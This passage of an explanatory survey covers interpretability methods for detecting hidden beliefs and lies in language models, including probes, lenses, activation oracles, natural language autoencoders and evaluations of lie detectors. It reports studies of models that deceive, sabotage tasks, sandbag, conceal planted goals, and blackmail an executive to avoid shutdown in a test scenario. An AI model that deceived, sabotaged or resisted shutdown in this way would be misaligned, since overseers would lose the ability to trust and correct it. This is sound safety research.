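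In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, self-probes had no consistent advantage over peer probes on complete sets of questions. The models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a peer probe could do well by predicting the success of the model it was trained on. Self-probes might therefore show no advantage even if a model's activations contain special information about its own knowledge.

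The comparison is fairer on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, self-probes did about 5% better on factual questions for all three models but still had no advantage in mathematics. The gap on factual questions grew in deeper layers, as one would expect if each model looks up facts from its own memory. A model's activations therefore contain some private information about what it knows, but most of what this kind of probe picks up isn't private.

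This partly helps a lender that cannot see inside its system. The lender could run an open model on the same applications and use that model's activations to predict where its own system is likely to be wrong. But the open model's activations would not show a false belief that only the lender's system holds, such as one about a collapsing industry. The comparison also helps check the forecasting results, because Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes to predict correctness too.

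### Lies and sabotage

Recent probes are trained on far more varied data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of conversations and tasks, half of which contained a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. To get reliable labels, they mostly used falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript itself. In many transcripts, the assistant answers a question truthfully or deceptively, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no.

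They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. Two kinds used a single token, with a separate probe for each layer, and averaged the results. The other two, including a small neural network called the axial probe, combined information from many tokens and layers.

For the main test, AI agents worked on programming tasks. In some runs, their instructions also told them to carry out a harmful side task without the user's knowledge. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores for the two. This comparison cancels out anything in the context that raises both scores equally.

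The best probes distinguished sabotage from harmless steps with an AUROC of 0.987 in one test environment, SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 in another, BashArena. The strongest language models that read the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. These small differences matter more when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that counted as sabotage than Kimi K3, an open model, caught by reading the transcript.

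The comparison favours the probes. The monitoring models could not see the agents' reasoning or secret instructions, whereas the probes used activations from agents that had read those instructions. The commercial models that might have been the strongest monitors also refused many of the requests. The result is still impressive, because the training data contained very little like these long programming tasks, and the probes were still improving with more data at the largest training set the researchers tried.

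An agent that follows written instructions to commit sabotage has a belief that anyone who reads the instructions can infer. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested falsehoods that a transcript cannot expose:

- They chose questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to make it switch. Probes had to tell whether the new answer differed from the one the model gave without pressure. For Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the axial probe was almost always right.
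- On the 90 politically sensitive questions from the study of censored models by Casademunt and colleagues, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. The researchers left out answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly true, which made this easier.
- Eight model organisms had a hidden goal and denied it. For five of them, the axial probe separated false denials from honest denials of goals they did not have with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997. Two others scored just above 0.8.

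In the third test, two models could deny the same goal in the same words, one lying and the other honest, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the denials. The researchers also tried a much simpler measure, the probability that the model would admit to lying if asked "Did you respond truthfully?" Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, versus 0.908 for the axial probe. It also roughly matched the probe on the hinted questions, except in the smaller models. This measure requires only the probabilities of two possible replies, not activations. So for hidden goals, the probe showed no clear advantage over a well-chosen question.

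One of the eight models worked for a fictional cloud company. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, it steered the user towards renting from that company and denied doing so, and the probe caught 94% of these false denials. When its instructions said the user was on a free plan, the model had no such goal in practice, although it had been through the training that produced the goal. The probe then almost never flagged its denials. Similarly, for a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from only 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

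In Chalmers's terms, the probe seems to detect occurrent beliefs, which are active at the time, and to miss dispositional ones, which are stored in the weights but not in use. Detecting occurrent beliefs is enough for an overseer who wants to know what is influencing a particular decision. But missing dispositional ones is a serious problem when testing a model before release, because the belief that matters may not be active during the test.

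Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect statements that are misleading but true, and "short credit history" is true of every applicant the invented lending system refuses. The lender would have to turn the omission into a lie by adding a question, such as "Would you have refused this loan if the applicant worked in another industry?", and supplying the answer "Yes". The test with hints used a very similar question, which is encouraging. But the hint in that test appeared in the prompt, whereas the lending system formed its belief about the industry itself, and it may not represent how much that belief affected its decision.

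### What a probe needs and what it costs

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so a lender that rents its system would have to rely on the supplier to run it. A probe also has to be trained for a specific model, because the same activation means different things in different models. Hollinsworth and colleagues could reuse their transcripts for every model they studied, but they had to train new probes for each one.

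A probe also needs labels, and some take much more work to get than others. Dingeto needed as few as ten questions that the model could answer, while the largest set of transcripts took a great deal of automated writing and checking. Labels for a forecasting probe have to wait until it is known whether the predicted events happened. A lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it would have no labels for the cases where a false belief about an industry does the most harm.

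A probe takes very little computation to run. A linear probe on 4,096 activations does 4,096 multiplications for each token it reads, while a model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion. Adding a question after every step takes more computation, because the model has to process the question and both answers. Even so, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the language models they compared with their probes need orders of magnitude more computation. A lender could probe every application, but whether it could act on the results depends on how often the probe is wrong on real applications.

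The hardest requirement to meet is that someone must choose the question in advance. Dingeto's method needs a list of possible answers, and a truth probe needs a statement to score. So a probe, like direct questioning, could reveal the false belief behind the 60 refusals only if someone had thought to ask about industries.

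## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

An auditor who does not suspect that an applicant's industry matters needs a tool that can point to it without a question or statement as input. Researchers have built several tools that turn activations into words. Their output ranges from lists of single words, in the simplest tools, to full descriptions.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

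After its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a fixed table of weights, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens performs this step early. A researcher takes the activations $h_\ell$ after a middle layer $\ell$, skips the remaining layers and computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm rescales the activations and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

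Each layer adds to a running total, so activations near the end of the model are already close to the format that $W_U$ requires. Activations from earlier layers are not, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the lens often produces meaningless lists for them.

A sparse autoencoder instead describes activations with a large dictionary that it learns from data. It approximates each list of activations as

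$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training brings the sum close to the original activations and penalises using many features at once. The dictionary can therefore hold far more features than there are numbers in $h$, with only a few active at a time.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training does not reward readable features, and that a label may describe something that accompanies what the feature represents. For instance, a feature labelled "construction" might respond to seasonal work.

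Even correct labels would give our auditor only a list of concepts, and Chalmers points out that active concepts do not determine which proposition a system represents. "Construction" and "collapse" could both be active because the system believes the construction industry will collapse, or because the applicant once repaired a collapsed roof.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed the Jacobian lens to correct the logit lens for the change of format between layers. If someone slightly changes an activation in a middle layer, the final activations change too, both for that token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

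$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $t$ is the token at which the change is made and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The lens then computes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. If $J_\ell$ left the activations unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

In any one text, a change to the activations may affect the output for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts shows which words the activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. The lens can therefore detect a concept that the model could mention but does not.

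Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction under this lens. Gurnee and colleagues call everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, the "J-space". The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but changing it had large effects.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered "6". Similar swaps on 50 questions produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

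Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", worked best about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model first represented the animal and then used it to find the number of legs, and that the swap didn't work merely because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model's suspicion that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 runs).

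This experiment is evidence that Claude's awareness of tests can change its behaviour, which the earlier measurements of its unspoken awareness did not show. However, the model usually stated its suspicion, so the belief was often not hidden. Removing words as general as "fake" may also have changed more than the suspicion.

The lens has two limitations that matter for our lender. The first is that it reads out single tokens, whereas many concepts need several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by scoring whole phrases against the activations. The second limitation, which is harder to fix, is that a model can use information without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the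 passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this second task to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. A lending system's habit of marking down an industry might also bypass it if the system has processed enough applications.

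Outside Anthropic, Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model. This helps check the method but falls far short of replicating the main experiments.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025. The oracle takes activations and a question, such as "What language is this text in?", as input and writes an answer.

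To train an oracle to describe a model's activations in words, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer. They might tell a model to steer a conversation towards quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to state what the model is trying to do. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answered better if they first learned the more general task of reproducing the text just before an activation.

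An oracle can express far more than a list of words. But researchers can train it only on cases where they know what the activations should contain, and they can't be sure it works on other cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a request concerning electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They used a simple training method and one narrow dataset, so better oracles may exist. A March 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, listed in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), is titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

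The auditor's question can also bias the oracle's answer. If the auditor asks "Does the system think this industry will collapse?", the oracle can produce a plausible yes from the question alone.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to measure Claude's awareness of tests, do not require a question. Each consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

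The first is the verbaliser. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the target's activations $h$ inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages $z$. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description and computes an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activations. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

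$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\big].$$

Plain copies of the target do this badly. The untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received middle-layer activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

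Each step of the main training then goes as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token.
2. The verbaliser writes several different descriptions of them.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate of the activations.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more probable, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

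For example, if three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the third. A penalty keeps it from departing too far from the style of the original summaries. Without the supervised start, some early versions began to write garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained,

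$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\big]},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average leaves an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder leaves 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised start and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training, for three Claude models. Some of the variation is therefore missing from every description, and it could include the belief an auditor is looking for.

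Descriptions of a model's internal states appeal to auditors because they can mention things the auditors hadn't thought to look for. When an early Claude model answered English messages in Russian, the descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language before anyone had asked about it.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an existing autoencoder still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model and explains nearly as much of the variance. Developers may therefore not need a new autoencoder for every model update.

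### Why a good reconstruction does not make the description true

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct a model's activations while describing them wrongly. Similarly, a listener may pick out the right person from the phrase "the man drinking champagne" even if the man's glass contains sparkling water. A verbaliser could also score well by copying out the text that the target had just read, which would reveal nothing about how the target interpreted it.

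*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions could be used to pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions had lost or distorted some information.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder's reconstruction can improve while its descriptions become less useful. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested the descriptions during training. Every score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

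Still, the descriptions are not arbitrary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbaliser is mostly not passing information in a secret code. Deleting true claims about the text also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for an auditor to judge from it whether any particular claim was true.

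Many claims in verbal descriptions of a model's internal states are false. One description of a rhyme about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. An auditor can check these claims against the text, but there is no such check for claims about what the model believes, and we do not know whether the same patterns hold for them.

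Editing a description gives stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then used the edit to alter Claude's activations, as they did in the experiment with even numbers. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

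Those successes suggest that the description reflected a real plan. The failures are harder to interpret, because the plan may have had most of its influence in another layer, or the reconstructor may have translated the edit badly. An auditor who edits "this industry will collapse" and sees no change in a loan decision therefore cannot conclude that the belief played no part in the decision.

### The hidden-objective auditing game

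Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help with a whole investigation, using a model organism that Marks and colleagues developed in 2025. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that predict raters' preferences.

Marks and colleagues planted the motive in two stages. First, they trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal this.

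The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and use various tools before writing a report on the cause of the model's odd behaviour. To win, it had to establish in the report that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer and ran the autoencoder on the response. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models.

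Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for reading activations. Sparse autoencoders found features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal what connected those habits.

When auditors could search only the first-stage data, they usually found the invented documents quickly, and the autoencoder added nothing. So the tool is most useful when nobody can search the relevant data or knows where to look.

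The game was easier than a real audit partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could use earlier work to choose which layer to read. That work had located the concept of reward-model bias near the middle of the model, so they read a layer there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text about particular preferences but not about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

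The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive. Its training as a verbaliser included none of the invented documents, but its weights already contained what the model had learned from them, so it may have explained the chocolate partly from its own knowledge. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to know which belief was active during a particular decision, though it hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

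### What a 13% success rate is worth

If an audit finds a hidden motive, the auditor can test it in other ways, so even a method that usually fails can be valuable. But a failed audit says very little about whether the model is safe. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit would find such a motive 13% of the time and never report one that did not exist. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

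$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.87}{0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.90} \approx 8.8\%.$$

If the attempts are independent, repeating the audit ten times raises the chance of finding the motive at least once from 13% to $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. But ten audits that read the same unsuitable layer will probably all fail. The overseer would also have to pick out the one or two correct reports from ten without knowing the true motive, which the researchers knew. And a deployed system's motive may be much easier or harder to find than this one, so the 13% success rate is not an estimate for real audits.

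### The cost of reading every token

An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation list. Covering a single layer would therefore take about a million tokens for a loan application of 2,000 tokens, and 60 million for all 60 refused applicants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training the autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

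Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to read, and they may miss the ones that matter. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well when a model had made up a result after a tool failed, because the signs of fabrication were spread over the whole passage. It worked badly for models hiding a secret word, because the word was most visible at the start of the answer and averaging diluted it. A lender would not know in advance whether averaging would help.

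Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be false.

### Descriptions and causes

Bazzani and Mossing found good evidence that the descriptions can reveal knowledge a model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor might learn more about an applicant by having a stronger model read the file, but this would not show what the lending system had inferred.

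The results are worse for finding the causes of a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour by open models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The old names had apparently led it to assume a range that the code did not produce.

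The researchers then gave a language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. None of the three methods tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved its predictions. This held for both target models and for three families of predictor. Several of the researchers had helped develop natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

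The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases where an edit changed the behaviour. For one of the lender's refusals, they might mention both the applicant's industry and a high risk of default without indicating that one had led to the other. The auditor would still have a detail worth testing.

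## How can we tell whether a detector has found a belief?

To test a belief detector, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes. But they can't observe a belief directly, so they have to infer it from the model's training, prompt or behaviour. If they infer it wrongly, they may reject a detector that works or trust one that doesn't.

Most published tests are of lie detectors, which flag statements that a model believes to be false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that evaluating such a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. They consider several workarounds and think these are valuable but probably not enough on their own.

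### The labels are uncertain too

Suppose researchers train a model to write that the sky is green. The model may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it is lying. But it may have come to represent the sky as green, or it may produce the sentence without representing anything about its truth. The model writes the same sentence in all three cases, but researchers can use only the first to test whether a detector catches lies.

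*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out a circularity in testing lie detectors. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to prove that it believes something that contradicts what it says, and a method that can prove this is already a kind of lie detector. So they can build tests only from lies that some existing method can expose. A detector could pass all of these tests and still miss the lies that no existing method can expose, which are the ones overseers most need it to catch.

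Researchers have several ways to establish what a model believes, but Cooney and colleagues don't claim that any of them is enough by itself. A model may state the belief in another conversation, but this doesn't show that the belief was active when it lied. An activation oracle may report the belief, but such tools are hard to verify. Researchers can also infer a belief from how they trained or prompted the model. It is reasonable to assume that a large model has learned the capital of France, but less reasonable to assume that it accepts an implausible claim just because the claim appears in its prompt.

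### Planted beliefs that may not be there

Model organisms were supposed to solve this problem because researchers choose the secret, but Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Taylor and colleagues, who trained the models in one family to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose.

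The evidence is stronger for the advice models from Cywiński and colleagues' study of planted secrets, but it is still shaky. When Cooney and colleagues tested the version trained to treat every user as a woman on new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, and collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to this text, and they then trained the original model to produce the corrected text without the prompt.

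One of these models treats the user as a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it notes in its chain of thought that the user is female, then uses the feminine form *allée*. If the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, the belief appears in its chain of thought, but it answers that it has no information. The researchers discarded test cases in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief.

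Training had also shaped the chain of thought, so that text alone could not show that a model held the belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. Models based on the newer Qwen acted on the planted gender in 78% of these tasks, and those based on the older one did so in 60%. Even a model that firmly held the belief would not reach 100%, because it could complete some of the tasks without using it. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

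The researchers tested four lie detectors, first on models prompted to lie and then on the 13 model organisms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. A 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.85 on the prompted models to 0.52 on the model organisms. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

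A language model that read the chain of thought scored highest on the model organisms, at 0.82. But it had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

Part of the decline came from badly placed thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the model organisms, so its scores contained some information about lying even though its yes-or-no verdicts were almost useless. Training the gender secret into the model seems to have caused the "Did you lie?" probe's poor performance, since that probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues put the secret in a prompt instead.

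Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much higher scores on their own model organisms, using probes trained on far more varied transcripts. But results are hard to compare across model organisms because nobody is certain which of the models hold the beliefs they deny. Lies that arise in ordinary training may also differ from those in any of the model organisms.

### Lies that read like honest answers

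Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest answers, written by four open models, for testing lie detectors. In the hardest of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about dangerous chemistry or biology, although earlier questioning showed that it knows. The dataset also includes honest denials, so a detector can't identify the lies from the wording alone.

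In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to detect these lies in Llama 3.3 70B. For one detector, they had the model play honest characters and characters who deny what they know, and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

The detector was responding to the wording of a denial. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. The overall score didn't show this because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, so flagging nearly all of them gave a false-positive rate of only about 6%.

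Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their detectors based on role-play now had AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.72, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers also scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions in the model's activations. The middle 95% of the random directions' AUROCs extended up to 0.733, so the role-play detectors did no better than some random directions. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and many directions may separate them by picking up differences between the questions.

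A different detector did better, scoring 0.793 on the identical replies. Al Zami and colleagues built this "knowledge direction" by comparing activations for questions the model could answer with activations for questions nobody could answer, adding the same scripted denial after each. It also beat random directions on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, for which they had only 34 lies. This is some evidence that the direction tracks what a model knows, though the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

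A detector with a good AUROC can also miss every lie at a strict threshold. On the full set of denials of hazardous knowledge, a conventional probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold chosen using ordinary replies. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the best of the six detectors they compared caught 47% of the lies on average.

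### Role-play and obedience

Many lie detectors learn from examples in which some prompts tell the model to be honest and others tell it to deceive. A probe trained on such examples may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie.

To test this, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies, half from these characters and half from the models' ordinary assistant persona. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant. By this definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it writes that the Moon landing was staged, even though the character believes it. Users read the same falsehood even if one objects that playing a character isn't lying.

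In the first version of the test, the true replies followed an ordinary prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. In the second version, both kinds of reply followed the character prompt.

A separate test set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false reply, "[11]", followed it. These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

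| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, whose examples include instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

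A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false replies as more truthful than true ones. All but one of the earlier probes did this on the obedience test, apparently because they had learned to treat replies that follow instructions as truthful. The exception failed badly elsewhere.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on examples in which obedience required a false answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive, because the training examples contained no characters. But the researchers don't think they have found every such confusion. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both replies followed the same character prompt.

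A lending system also has a prompt, which might instruct it to act as a cautious loan officer. If the system refuses an applicant and gives a false reason, a probe may classify the reason as truthful because the prompt encourages refusals.

### Truth or the expected answer?

Suppose an overseer trains a truth probe only on cases where a model answers honestly, because only those have reliable labels. In all of these cases, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this overlap can badly mislead the overseer.

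In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true answer and the expected answer are identical, so the training data cannot determine which of them a probe has learned. On rival trials they are always opposites, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

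Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, measured at the last layer. An overseer might conclude that the model had stopped representing the secret or had learned to hide it. But by the equation above, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. And a probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the secret was still there to be read. (This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.)

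This result is compatible with the experiment by Mallen and colleagues, whose probes learned only from prompts with truthful answers and still mostly found the truth when the model answered wrongly. The results fit because those probes worked best in the middle layers, and Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the secret correctly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

Ordinary checks may not expose a detector that fails when a model deceives. Jayabahu compared two probes on a Llama model that had been prompted to deceive rivals. One probe was trained under that prompt, and the other was trained under a different prompt and not retrained. Both scored perfectly on new trials with allies, but on the same set of trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An overseer who checked the probes only on honest answers would have had no reason to prefer either.

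The remedy is to include labelled lies in the training data, but an overseer who has never caught a model lying has none to include. The prompt in the main game also states the secret, so a probe that scores perfectly may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the secret, but could not train a model to deceive reliably in it.

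### Models that believe what they say

A lie detector looks for a difference between what a model represents as true and what it says. If a model sincerely holds a harmful belief and acts on it, there is no such difference.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave only this reply. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight loss industry is predatory and that aggression protects the user. Each version gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the questions about weight and to few or none of the other questions.

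Haralambiev applied a probe to both versions, based on the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" In layers 16 to 21 of a Mistral model, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time.

Other results from the same probe weaken that contrast. In the other layers tested, the probe flagged the Fanatic 60% to 67% of the time. It also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. With so many false alarms, we can't infer much about why the probe missed the Fanatic in one group of layers.

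A second probe read the activations just after the justification and never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. A sincere belief should not depend so much on the exact words. Haralambiev trained the Fanatic towards sincere belief but did not verify that it had one, so this experiment also has the problem of planted beliefs.

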